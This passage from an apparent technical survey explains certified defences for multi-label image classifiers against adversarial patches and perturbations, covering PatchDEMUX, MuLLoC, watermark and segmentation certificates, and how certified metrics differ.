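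| Defended, clean | 85.3 | 81.0 | 92.6 |
| Certified label by label | 41.8 | 34.9 | 54.9 |
| Location-aware certification | 44.9 | 37.5 | 56.0 |

On MS-COCO, the defence lowers the clean score by 5.9 points for the transformer and 6.6 for the ResNet. The transformer's advantage is larger on the certified scores, at about seven points. Jacob and colleagues suggest this may be because the transformer was trained with masking similar to the defence's. The two networks also differ in architecture and input size, so these results don't show which difference is responsible.

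The defence reduces precision on clean images mainly when a user wants to find a large share of the objects. On MS-COCO, it lowers the transformer's precision from 99.7% to 99.2% at 50% recall and from 96.1% to 87.8% at 75% recall.

Certified precision drops at a much lower recall. With location-aware certification, it is 95.7% at a certified recall of 25%, 56.0% at 50% and 26.4% at 75%. With a high threshold, the classifier is therefore guaranteed to find a quarter of the true labels with few false ones, even under attack. A guarantee of finding three quarters of them can come with almost three false labels for every true one.

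Location-aware certification helps most in the middle of this range. At 50% certified recall, it raises precision by about five points from 51.0% (51.6% in a table in the supplement). At 25% recall, it adds only 0.3 points.

On VOC 2007, PatchDEMUX lowers the clean score by 3.5 points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the higher scores on VOC than on MS-COCO to its smaller number of classes. With only 20 possible labels, a picture has far fewer absent ones that could become false positives. They put the advantage at about seven points for defended clean performance and twelve for certified performance. These figures understate the advantage, because the MS-COCO network had extra training on masked pictures and the VOC network did not. Without that training, the MS-COCO scores are 83.8 for clean pictures and 38.0 for location-aware certification, about 9 and 18 points below the VOC scores.

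Location-aware certification adds only 1.1 points on VOC 2007. One likely reason is that its pictures average about 1.4 distinct labels. If a picture's only true label fails certification, there is no other true label that the patch might be unable to attack at the same time.

### How the average precision is calculated

The average precision in these results differs from the usual measure in ways that lower the scores. Jacob and colleagues sweep one threshold for all labels, from 0 to 0.99999, and compute pooled precision and recall at each setting. This resembles ranking all image-label pairs together rather than averaging separate scores for each label.

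PatchDEMUX measures the area under the precision-recall curve only from 25% recall upward and divides it by 0.75, so that a perfect classifier scores 100. Some points below 25% recall would require thresholds so close to 1 that floating-point errors appear. Starting every curve at 25% also makes all the areas cover the same range of recall.

Precision is highest in the omitted quarter of the curve. If precision there is no lower than at 25% recall, adding that quarter back gives an estimate of the full area. The transformer's scores on MS-COCO would then be about 93.4 for the undefended classifier, 88.9 for the defended one on clean pictures and 58 for location-aware certification. The defense's loss on clean pictures would fall from 5.9 to about 4.4 points, and the gap between the defended classifier's clean and certified scores from 40 to about 31. The published numbers can still be used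 to compare settings within this paper, but not to compare it with papers that compute average precision over the whole curve.

The certified score is also conservative because each point on the certified curve assumes the worst patch for that threshold, so the attacker may use a different patch at every point. In a real attack, the altered image is the same at every threshold.

### Training on masked pictures

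Certification depends on correct predictions for images with two masks, which ordinary training images don't have. Xiang and colleagues therefore used Random Cutout, which places two square masks at random positions on each training image, each covering at most 25% of the image's area.

Random positions may rarely include the pair of masks that produces the highest loss, so Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed training on the highest-loss masks. Checking every pair for every training picture would be slow, because 36 masks give 666 combinations. Their method, Greedy Cutout, instead searches greedily, choosing one mask and then the other, which takes about 72 checks.

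Jacob and colleagues trained their MS-COCO transformer for five more epochs with each method:

| Average precision | No masked training | Random Cutout | Greedy Cutout, 6 × 6 masks | Greedy Cutout, 3 × 3 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 91.4 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Defended, clean | 83.8 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Certified label by label | 35.0 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| Location-aware certification | 38.0 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 45.1 |

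Masked training raises the defended classifier's certified average precision by six to seven points and its clean performance by one to two. The improvement from location-aware certification stays at about three points in every column, so the benefits of the two methods add up.

The extra training slightly lowers the accuracy of the undefended network, so the drop in clean accuracy depends on which undefended network is the baseline. The published drop of 5.9 points is between the same fine-tuned network with and without the defence. The best defended version is 6.2 points below the original network, which scores 91.4. Without masked training, the drop from the original network would be 7.7 points.

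### Patch size and number of masks

A larger assumed patch requires larger masks. Jacob and colleagues tested four patch sizes on MS-COCO with 36 masks and no masked training. The mask areas in this table follow from PatchCleanser's formula.

| Patch area | Approximate area of each mask | Defended, clean | Location-aware certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 85.7 | 51.2 |
| 2% | 8% | 83.8 | 38.0 |
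| 8% | 16% | 80.1 | 19.7 |
| 32% | 40% | 70.0 | 6.2 |

Clean performance falls slowly, partly because the defence can still detect any object that no single mask hides. Certification must hold under two masks at once, and two of the largest masks can hide more than 70% of the picture. With masks that large, the certified score of 6.2 is close to worthless, since returning all 80 labels for every picture would give a precision of about 4%.

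Even for a patch covering 0.5% of the image, the certified gap is almost 35 points. At that patch size, each mask has about ten times the area of the patch, because 36 masks have to cover every possible patch position. With more masks, each could be smaller, but the number of mask pairs grows with the square of the number of masks.

For a 2% patch, the effect of using fewer masks is uneven:

| Masks | Approximate area of each mask | Defended, clean | Location-aware certification |
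|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 33% | 78.7 | 17.7 |
| 4 × 4 | 13% | 82.5 | 36.0 |
| 6 × 6 | 8% | 83.8 | 38.0 |

Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 16 lowers performance on clean pictures by only about one point and certified performance by two. Reducing it further to four more than halves the certified score. With four masks, a pair in opposite corners hides about 63% of the picture, and few objects remain recognizable under every pair.

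### Running time

Computation is a further cost of the defence, separate from the loss of clean accuracy. Jacob and colleagues measured the median time per picture for 2,000 random MS-COCO images, processed one at a time:

| Setting | 2 × 2 masks | 4 × 4 masks | 6 × 6 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 31 ms | 31 ms | 31 ms |
| Defence for one label | 201 ms | 675 ms | 1.5 s |
| Defence for all 80 labels | 317 ms | 1.9 s | 5.7 s |

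With 36 masks, the full defence takes about 180 times as long as the undefended network. Using 16 masks cuts this time by two thirds, with the small loss in performance described above. Even the fastest setting handles about three images per second in this test, which would be slow for a vehicle that has to react to live video.

With 36 masks, protecting 80 labels takes only about four times as long as protecting one, because the network scores all 80 labels on each masked picture and the defence stores and reuses these scores. The increase comes mainly from the second round, which the defence can skip only if the first-round answers agree for every label. With more labels, at least one is more likely to cause a disagreement.

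These times are for unaltered pictures. Attacked pictures should often take longer, because a patch that changes the prediction makes the first-round answers disagree. An attacker could design a patch to slow the system down, but the network would have to process at most 666 different masked versions of each picture.

Xiang and colleagues describe a variant of PatchCleanser whose worst-case running time grows linearly with the number of masks instead of quadratically, but it is less accurate on clean images. *PatchCURE* (2023) allows double masking on a network's intermediate feature maps as well as on the image itself. When the feature maps are masked, the layers before the masks would run once per image, and only the later layers would have to run again for each mask.

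## MuLLoC: exact verification of which labels are robust

MuLLoC verifies a trained network directly, whereas MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX each wrap the network in a slower procedure that is easier to certify. Given a network, an image and a set of allowed changes, MuLLoC determines for every label whether an attacker could add it to the prediction or remove it. In *Robustness Verification of Multi-label Neural Network Classifiers*, Mour and Drachsler-Cohen (2024) present it as the first deterministic verifier to do this. MuLLoC is sound and complete, so with enough time it gives a correct answer for every label, without the small probability of error in MultiGuard's certificates.

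### What makes a label robust

A verifier checks a neighbourhood, the set of all pictures the attacker could make from the original. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for example, the neighbourhood is an L∞ ball, and a single-label network is locally robust if the correct class scores highest for every picture in the ball.

When a classifier can return several labels, a label is robust if the classifier predicts it for every picture in the neighbourhood or for none of them. If the classifier returns *person*, *cup* and *bowl* for a kitchen photograph, *cup* is robust when no allowed change to the photograph removes it, and *dog* is robust when no allowed change adds it.

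A robust label can be wrong. The model may predict *bowl* for a kitchen with no bowl, and if that label is robust, an attacker cannot change the wrong prediction. A user can check whether labels are robust on a new photograph without knowing what it shows. On an annotated test image, every true label that is both predicted and robust is a guaranteed true positive.

### Why the number of cases explodes

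With a threshold rule, a verifier could check each label separately by finding the lowest or highest score that label can reach. Top-k lists are harder to verify because a label's place depends on the other labels' scores. Mour and Drachsler-Cohen don't specify the rule in their abstract, but their emphasis on the number of predicted labels and on comparing labels in pairs suggests top-k. The explanation below assumes top-k.

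Suppose a classifier chooses from 20 labels. If it returns only one, an attacker can remove that label by raising any of the other 19 above it, so 19 comparisons are enough to check it. If it returns three, the attacker can remove one of them only by raising three other labels above it in the same image, and any of 969 possible groups of three would work. With 80 labels and a list of ten, there are about 1.4 trillion possible groups of ten.

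According to Mour and Drachsler-Cohen, the complexity grows by a factor exponential in the product of the number of labels and the number of predicted labels. Such a factor can come from using a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a label with a place in the list of predicted labels. Twenty labels and three places need 60 variables, which have about 10^18 combinations. Most of these are impossible because each place holds exactly one label, and a solver can rule out many others together. The exponential factor therefore describes the worst case and does not predict the running time.

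### Writing a network as linear constraints

Most of the computation in a convolutional network is weighted sums, which are linear. The usual exception is the ReLU unit, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can represent a ReLU exactly. A MILP solver maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

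Suppose a ReLU unit has the input z = 2x − 1, where x is a pixel value that the attacker can set anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Then z lies between −0.4 and 0.4. A binary variable a records whether the unit is on (1) or off (0), and the output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0,
y ≥ z,
y ≤ 0.4 · a,
y ≤ z + 0.4 · (1 − a).

If a = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z. Since y ≥ z as well, y must equal z. If a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the outputs the ReLU unit can produce.

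If the attacker could only set x between 0.6 and 0.7, z would always be positive, so the unit would always be on and the equation y = z would describe it without a binary variable. Larger neighbourhoods usually make a network harder to verify because more of its units can be either on or off.

The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier but allows some outputs that the network cannot produce. At z = 0, for instance, a = 0.5 allows y to be as high as 0.2, although the true output is 0. If this looser problem contains no successful attack, the network is safe. Otherwise, the solver may have to split the problem into one case with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and do the same for other units. Thirty undecided units can produce more than a billion combinations.

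*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes exact certification as NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Existing software can still solve some of these problems. For example, *MIPVerify*, a public program for piecewise-linear networks, finds the closest adversarial example to an image or proves that none exists within a bounded family of changes.

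In practice, a complete verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025), the verifier Marabou reached a conclusive answer every time, but the networks had a single layer of ten neurons. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes hard verification problems as often infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

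### Fast queries before the exact analysis

MuLLoC therefore tries to decide as many labels as possible with what Mour and Drachsler-Cohen call fast optimistic queries. It then analyses any undecided labels exactly.

In one kind of query, called sampling, MuLLoC runs the network on pictures from the neighbourhood. If *cup* is missing from the list for one of them, that picture is a counterexample and proves that *cup* is not robust. The same picture may also show that other labels have entered or left the list. But finding no counterexample in a million pictures wouldn't prove that *cup* is robust.

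Random samples can also miss attacks that are easy to find by other means. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each of 4,096 pixel values by a fixed step, and each step shifts the gap between two scores by the same amount. Choosing the best direction for every value changes the gap 64 times as much as a typical random choice, because random changes mostly cancel out.

Pairwise analysis checks for these changes directly, two labels at a time. For example, it checks whether the score for *bowl* can rise above the score for *cup* anywhere in the neighbourhood. Numerical optimization can find a picture where this happens, typically by following the gradient of the difference between the two scores. If it finds none, a MILP solver can determine whether one exists.

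The abstract doesn't explain how MuLLoC combines these comparisons, but the top-k rule alone gives two sufficient conditions for robustness. With c labels, a predicted label is robust if at least c − k specific labels stay below it throughout the neighbourhood, since at most k − 1 labels can then be above it. An unpredicted label is robust if at least k specific labels stay above it throughout the neighbourhood.

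Comparing labels in pairs can therefore avoid checking the huge number of groups. With 20 labels, three of them predicted, there are only 51 pairs of one predicted and one unpredicted label. If the predicted label keeps the higher score in every pair, all 20 labels are robust.

### A case with three labels

Pairwise comparisons are not always enough. Suppose a classifier has three labels and returns the two with the highest scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the attacker control a single number t between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the picture unaltered. The scores are

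person = 0.6,
cup = 0.7 − 0.4t,
bowl = 0.2 + 0.6t.

| t | Person | Cup | Bowl | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | cup, person |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 | person, cup |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | bowl, person |

Comparing *bowl* with *cup* is enough to determine whether each label is robust. The difference between their scores is t − 0.5, so numerical optimization increases t until it reaches 1. When the network is run on the picture at t = 1, *bowl* enters the list and *cup* leaves it, so neither label is robust.

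The comparisons leave *person* undecided. It would be robust if it always ranked above *cup* or always ranked above *bowl*, but *cup* ranks above it when t is below 0.25, and *bowl* does when t is above about 0.67. *Person* could still be robust, because it leaves the list only if both labels rank above it in the same picture.

An exact analysis has to consider both rivals at once. In a standard encoding, each rival gets a binary variable r, which can be 1 only if that rival's score is at least as high as that of *person*:

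cup − person ≥ −(1 − r_cup),
bowl − person ≥ −(1 − r_bowl),
r_cup + r_bowl ≥ 2.

When r is 0, its constraint only requires the rival to be no more than 1 point behind *person*, which is always true here. The last line forces both variables to be 1, so t would have to be at most 0.25 and at least 0.67. No t satisfies both, so *person* is robust.

For a real network, the solver would handle these constraints together with those for the ReLU units. With more labels, the last line would require at least k of the variables to be 1, so the solver could search all groups of rivals in one problem instead of being given each group separately. Mour and Drachsler-Cohen call their encoding novel, but their abstract does not give the details, so it may differ from this one.

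The example also shows a limit of exact answers about individual labels. If the picture contains a person, a cup and a bowl, the classifier returns two true labels whatever the attacker does, because *person* takes one of the two places and either *cup* or *bowl* takes the other. But only *person* is robust, so counting robust labels guarantees just one true label.

A joint certificate could capture this. The solver could compute exactly the smallest number of true labels in the list at any point in the neighbourhood, which MultiGuard only bounds from below. The abstract, however, describes only label-by-label answers.

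### Results

Mour and Drachsler-Cohen evaluated MuLLoC on convolutional networks for three multi-label image datasets. MuLLoC took 23.22 minutes on average to classify all labels as robust or not, and the fast queries classified 96.84% of the labels.

This percentage counts both the labels that MuLLoC proved robust and those for which it found an attack, so it does not measure robustness. Even a network on which every label was vulnerable could have a high percentage. The abstract does not give the share of labels that were robust.

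The exact analysis had to settle the remaining 3.16% of labels, which would be about six labels for every ten pictures in a dataset with 20 labels. These may still account for much of the running time, since the faster methods could not settle them.

The abstract also doesn't name the datasets or give the sizes of the networks and perturbations. The paper cites PASCAL VOC, the satellite image collection BigEarthNet and the handwritten digit dataset MultiDigitMNIST, but it may not have tested on them. Without the missing details, it is hard to estimate from the mean of 23.22 minutes how long MuLLoC would take on another network.

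Mour (2024) reported somewhat different results in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Label Neural Network Classifiers*, a thesis seminar held almost five months before the conference talk. The mean time was 17 minutes, and 94.62% of the queries were fast. The later version settled more labels quickly but took longer on average. The tests may have changed in between, and a few very hard labels can raise the mean considerably.

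If the 23-minute average is for verifying one picture at a time, verifying 500 pictures in sequence would take about eight days. A developer could do this before releasing a classifier, but it would be too slow to run on each camera frame.

### Clean accuracy and the choice of network

Verification alone does not affect clean accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged. It also does not fix weaknesses, so if MuLLoC finds that an attacker can remove the label *cup*, the developer has to retrain or replace the network.

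Requiring exact verification can still reduce clean accuracy by restricting which networks a developer can use. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit for exact methods at about 100,000 activations. ResNet50, which Hu and colleagues used on MS-COCO, has about 800,000 ReLU units in its first layer alone for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Many of these units may stay on or stay off throughout a small neighbourhood of the image, but the network has dozens of further layers.

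The linear constraints above also cannot exactly represent the vision transformer behind PatchDEMUX's best results, because transformers multiply some of their intermediate values by one another. MultiGuard and PatchDEMUX avoid both problems because their proofs use only the base classifier's outputs, whatever its architecture.

Replacing a large network that can't be verified with a smaller one that can may reduce clean accuracy slightly on handwritten digits, which small networks already recognize well, and much more on crowded photographs. Mour and Drachsler-Cohen's abstract gives no clean accuracy figures, so the loss for the networks they verified remains unknown.

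## Other certificates for images with many outputs

Certificates also exist for watermark detectors and segmentation networks, which, like multi-label classifiers, produce many outputs from one image. An attacker must use a single altered image to change those outputs. A more general method combines separate certificates for any model with many outputs, but it helps only if different outputs depend on different parts of the image.

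### Watermark bits as labels

A company that generates images can hide a string of bits in each one, so a detector can later recognize it as AI-generated. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove limits on how many of these bits an attacker can change with a perturbation of bounded L2 norm. Their detector reports a watermark if at least 25 of the 30 decoded bits match the correct string, which is a bitwise accuracy of at least 0.83.

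They smooth the decoder by running it on many noisy copies of the image, and they compare three ways of combining the results.

The multi-class variant takes a majority vote on each bit and counts the correct bits whose certified radius is at least R, so its certificates are per-label.

The multi-label variant treats each position in the string as a label, which applies if the bit there is 1. The smoothed decoder sets the k positions with the most votes to 1 and the rest to 0. If the correct watermark has d ones and MultiGuard's theorem proves that at least e of them survive, the bitwise accuracy of an m-bit watermark is at least

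1 − (d + k − 2e)/m.

With d = k = 15, every lost 1 also creates a false 1 elsewhere, so each loss changes two bits. The detector tolerates two losses but not three.

The regression variant computes the bitwise accuracy of each noisy copy and takes the median. Under attack, this median cannot fall below the Φ(−R/σ) quantile of the accuracies on the unattacked image. At R = σ, that is roughly the 16th percentile.

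The regression variant gives the best certified results, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its better handling of correlations between bits. Suppose the decoder gets four of the 30 bits wrong on every noisy copy, but different ones each time. Each bit is then right on about 87% of copies, and at σ = 0.1 its certified radius is about 0.11. Beyond that radius the multi-class variant certifies nothing. The regression variant can certify detection up to a radius of about 0.32, because every copy has 26 correct bits. The number of copies (10,000) sets that limit.

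The median can also do worse than a majority vote. If six of the 30 bits were wrong on each copy, again spread evenly, the vote would still recover all 30, but the median accuracy would be 0.80 and the detector would miss the watermark even without an attack.

Considering labels jointly, as MultiGuard does, helps the multi-label variant little here. By default, k' and k both equal the number of ones in the watermark, so no group of true labels is large enough for the group terms to help.

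Jiang and colleagues plot the certified error rates but do not give numbers for each variant. They do not tabulate results on unattacked images either, but smoothing seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, because both the original and the smoothed detector had error rates close to zero under white-box attacks with small perturbations. As JPEG compression got stronger, the original detector's miss rate rose to 25% while the smoothed detector's stayed near zero, though this result was measured rather than proven.

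A watermark is easier to protect than a label in a photograph because its designers control the signal. They can jointly train the network that embeds the bits and the one that reads them through noise. An image classifier has to use the photograph as it is, even if the object to be labeled is a small cup that is hard to see.

Regression smoothing also requires the correct answer. The detector has the correct watermark, so it can compute the accuracy of every copy, but a multi-label classifier could use this method only on annotated test images.

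### Segmentation and the option to abstain

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, such as *road* or *car*. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) certify these predictions with SegCertify, introduced in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. One unstable pixel could reduce a single radius for the whole image to zero, so SegCertify abstains on any pixel whose most frequent class does not provably have more than a share τ of the votes. The other pixels all get the same radius, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 when σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

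An image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels requires about two million statistical tests, and the probability that all of them are right must be 99.9%. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone would need 89 matching votes. The Bonferroni correction for all the pixels raises this to 98.

Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which controls the same overall error but is less strict. It tests the pixels with the strongest evidence first and relaxes the requirement as they pass. If 90% of pixels have passed, the next one needs only 97 votes. With 20 or 80 labels instead of two million pixels, the choice of correction matters much less. Holm also works on yes-or-no tests against a fixed threshold, so it would not directly replace the probability bounds that MultiGuard needs.

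Fischer and colleagues tested 100 images each from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 scored classes, and Pascal Context, which has 59. The results below are for networks that process each image at half its width and height. The certified rows use τ = 0.75.

| Model | Certified radius | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes abstentions | Pascal Context accuracy | Pascal Context abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
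| Ordinary network | none | 96% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Network trained on noise | none | 89% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 48% | 9% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.33 | 0.22 | 87% | 8% | 50% | 11% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 36% | 21% |

Unlike the MultiGuard experiments, these include an undefended baseline. At σ = 0.25, almost all of the accuracy loss comes from replacing the ordinary network with one trained on noisy images. Certification changes accuracy by only about a point more, even though the model abstains on some pixels. Fischer and colleagues conclude that it mostly abstains where it would have been wrong or on pixels from unscored classes.

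SegCertify uses the same procedure to predict and to certify, and abstains when it cannot certify an answer. Its accuracy on clean images is therefore also its certified accuracy at radius R. The gap between the two disappears because abstentions count as errors on clean images, not because the proof is better.

The same rule would work for a multi-label classifier that decides each label by a vote. Suppose a kitchen photograph gives these vote shares:

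| Label | In the picture | Votes for the label | Answer by majority | Answer with τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | yes | 97% | yes | yes |
| cup | yes | 80% | yes | yes |
| chair | yes | 62% | yes | abstain |
| knife | yes | 55% | yes | abstain |
| bowl | no | 40% | no | abstain |
| dog | no | 2% | no | no |

The majority vote is right about all six labels. With abstention, every prediction the classifier makes is certified, but it makes predictions for only three of the six labels, and recall on the unaltered image drops from 100% to 50%.

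Average accuracy can hide which classes lose the most predictions to abstention. SegCertify tends to abstain where different classes meet, so small objects, which consist mostly of edge pixels, are likely to be affected most. In a stricter Pascal Context test, with τ = 0.95 and σ = 0.25 at quarter scale, pixel accuracy was 29%, compared with 33% for the noise-trained network, but mean intersection over union, which gives every class equal weight, fell from 0.08 to 0.01.

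The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the printed theorem suggests. According to the theorem, the model's output on a certified pixel stays the same under attack, but the proof shows only that the pixel's most frequent class does. If a class has 80% of the votes at σ = 0.25, a perturbation of norm 0.17 can lower its share to about 57%. That is still a majority, but it is below τ = 0.75, so the model would abstain on that pixel in the attacked image. An attacker may therefore be able to remove a *car* label even when the certificate rules out changing it to *road*.

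*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adds a hierarchy of classes to SegCertify. A multi-label classifier with a hierarchy could give a less specific answer instead of abstaining, for example *dog* when the votes for *poodle* are too divided. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies pixel-by-pixel certificates to attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision.

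### One budget for all outputs

SegCertify uses one radius for all pixels but certifies each pixel separately. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2021) introduced a certificate that accounts for the attacker having to divide one budget among the outputs. It relies on locality, meaning that each output depends on only part of the input, so changes outside that part do not affect that output.

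Suppose a system detects a person in the left third of a picture, a cup in the middle third and a dog in the right third. Separate certificates show that changing *person* requires a perturbation with an L2 norm of at least 0.3 inside the left third, and that changing *cup* or *dog* requires at least 0.4 inside that object's third. The attacker's perturbation across the whole picture has an L2 norm of at most R.

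Squared norms add up across the thirds, so changing *person* costs at least 0.09 of the squared budget R², and changing *cup* or *dog* costs at least 0.16. Let bᵢ be the amount spent on third i, let rᵢ be that output's certified radius, and let tᵢ be 1 if the output survives and 0 if it may change. The joint certificate is the solution to

minimize t₁ + t₂ + t₃
subject to bᵢ ≥ (1 − tᵢ) · rᵢ² for each i, and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≤ R².

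At R = 0.45, an attacker who used the whole budget on a single output could change any one of them, so separate certificates guarantee nothing. But the squared budget is only about 0.20, and changing any two outputs requires at least 0.25. At most one output can therefore change, and at least two must stay unchanged.

| Largest perturbation R | Outputs certified separately | Outputs certified jointly |
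|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

With thousands of outputs, this mixed-integer program may take too long to solve. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let each tᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. The result is never higher than the exact one, so it is still a valid guarantee. At R = 0.45, the relaxed program gives a lower bound of about 1.3 surviving outputs. The true number is whole, so it must be at least 2.

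The joint bound gives no gain if every output depends on the whole picture. A perturbation of norm 0.45 anywhere would then count in full against all three outputs and could exceed all three radii at once. Outputs usually do depend on the whole picture in photographs. Fischer and colleagues note that modern segmentation networks commonly rely on global information, and a multi-label network also uses the scene to recognize objects. MultiGuard can still improve on separate certificates in this case, because its group terms come from labels competing for votes. PatchDEMUX's location-aware certification is closer to the collective method, since both depend on where the attacker changes the picture.

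Schuchardt and colleagues tested their method on graphs, including Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes and where each prediction depended only on nodes up to two links away. The average certifiable radius rose from about 7 deleted attributes to about 352. The larger radius does not apply to individual nodes, because an attacker may still need only a few deletions to change the prediction for one chosen node. Changing many predictions requires separate deletions in many parts of the graph.

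### Different noise for different parts of the picture

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, extend the idea to networks whose outputs depend mainly, but not only, on nearby parts of the picture. They divide the picture into a grid and smooth the predictions for each cell with a different noise pattern, weak in the cell itself and stronger further away. An output whose class has a vote share of q is safe if

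Σ (δⱼ/sⱼ)² < (Φ⁻¹(q))²,

where δⱼ is the change to pixel value j and sⱼ is the standard deviation of the noise there. Changes to the noisier, distant parts count for less, so an attacker again has to divide the budget.

Suppose that each of the three outputs again has 95% of the votes, and that the noise is 0.25 in an output's own third of the image and 1.0 in the other two. Changing one output requires a perturbation of norm at least 0.41, changing two requires at least 0.56, and changing all three requires at least 0.67. A perturbation of norm 0.5 can therefore change at most one output, although separate certificates would not guarantee any of them. With the same votes and noise of 0.25 everywhere, the certificates could not rule out a perturbation of norm 0.41 changing all three.

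On 100 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2012, localized smoothing improved both clean performance and certified robustness in some settings. In one comparison, it raised the mean intersection over union from 46.3% to 52.4% and the average certifiable radius from 0.24 to 0.25. But the method needs separate noisy copies for each noise pattern, which came to 153,600 copies per picture with 15 grid cells and 10,240 copies per cell. Uniform smoothing did better over most of the range when Schuchardt and colleagues gave it the same total, although localized smoothing kept an advantage for some of the more accurate models.

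Using this for multi-label classification would raise a further problem, because an object such as a cup may be anywhere in the picture and the defender doesn't know where to use less noise. The defender could get around this by testing each grid cell for a cup and reporting *cup* if any cell tests positive. An attacker would then have to change every cell that contains evidence of a cup to hide it, but only one cell to add a false cup. Such a system would probably gain more in certified recall than in certified precision.

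### After PatchDEMUX

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no certified multi-label image classifier published after PatchDEMUX (May 2025). The searches covered work on chest X-rays and on vision-language models, which process images and text together. They did not cover papers that cite PatchDEMUX, so a later system may exist.

A certificate would be useful in medical imaging, where the attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* tries to make a classifier wrong about every disease that is present. Even a certified intersection size of one would guarantee that the attack cannot fully succeed within the certified radius. Adversarial training, the defence used in that paper, cannot guarantee this. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, apply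 randomized smoothing to medical models and find that adapting both the prompts and the image-processing side is essential.

Other certificates for vision-language models reduce the output to one answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts generated answers into classes and certifies the majority class. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a filter that labels an image and its accompanying text together as safe or unsafe. The attacker can alter both the image and the text, with a separate limit on each.

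*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) comes closer to multi-label classification. It describes how to limit an average loss under attack, such as the false negative rate, which is the share of true labels that a classifier misses. The user adjusts the classifier on calibration images until the average loss is low enough. The worst case for this loss has the same form as in ordinary smoothing, so perturbations of size up to R can raise an average miss rate of p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ). To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% for perturbations up to half of σ, the user would have to calibrate to about 3.7%.

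The method needs only one noisy copy of each new picture, compared with MultiGuard's 1,000, but it limits the miss rate only on average, so the classifier may miss every label in one picture if it does well enough on others. It may also meet the target by returning long lists with many false labels.

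## What the certified metrics measure and why their numbers cannot be ranked

The systems described so far differ in how they prove their guarantees and how they score them. The same proven labels can score anywhere from 0 to more than 90%, depending on the metric, so a higher published number does not necessarily mean a stronger defence.

### One picture scored several ways

Suppose a classifier with 80 labels receives a picture of a person, a cup and a knife. Certification succeeds for *person* and *cup* but fails for *knife*. It also succeeds for 72 of the 77 absent labels, so an attacker might add any of the other five. A second classifier always returns ten labels, and its certified intersection size for this picture is two.

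| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, class by class | 2/(2 + 5) | 29% |
| Recall, class by class | 2/(2 + 1) | 67% |
| Precision of the ten-label list | 2/10 | 20% |
| Recall of the ten-label list | 2/3 | 67% |
| F1 of the ten-label list | 4/13 | 31% |
| Share of all 80 labels certified | (2 + 72)/80 | 92.5% |
| Exact set of labels certified | six labels fail | 0 |

The class-by-class scores follow Jacob and colleagues, and the scores for the ten-label list follow *MultiGuard*. The example assumes that both classifiers keep two true labels under attack, although one proof covers a patch and the other covers a small change to the whole picture. A real network might keep two labels under one attack and none under the other.

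The two definitions of precision are the same fraction. If two of ten returned labels are certain to be true, up to eight can be false, and 2/(2 + 8) is 2/10. The results differ because the threshold classifier can return at most five false labels, while the ten-label list can contain up to eight.

The prediction rule also affects the certified gap. On the unaltered picture, the threshold classifier may return exactly the three correct labels, for a precision of 100%, while the ten-label list cannot exceed 30%. Under attack, the guaranteed precision falls by 71 points for the threshold classifier and by at most 10 for the ten-label classifier, whose gap is smaller only because its precision was low to begin with.

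### What each score leaves out

When a classifier predicts a fixed number of labels, certified precision adds almost nothing to certified recall because the two differ only by a constant factor for any given image. Neither metric measures how well the classifier avoids false labels.

Class-by-class precision measures false labels, but it falls as the number of possible labels grows. In the example, certification fails for 6.5% of the absent labels. At the same failure rate, a classifier with 20 labels would have about one uncertified absent label and a certified precision of 64%. A classifier with 1,000 labels would be no worse at judging any single label, but it would have about 65 uncertified absent labels and a certified precision of 3%.

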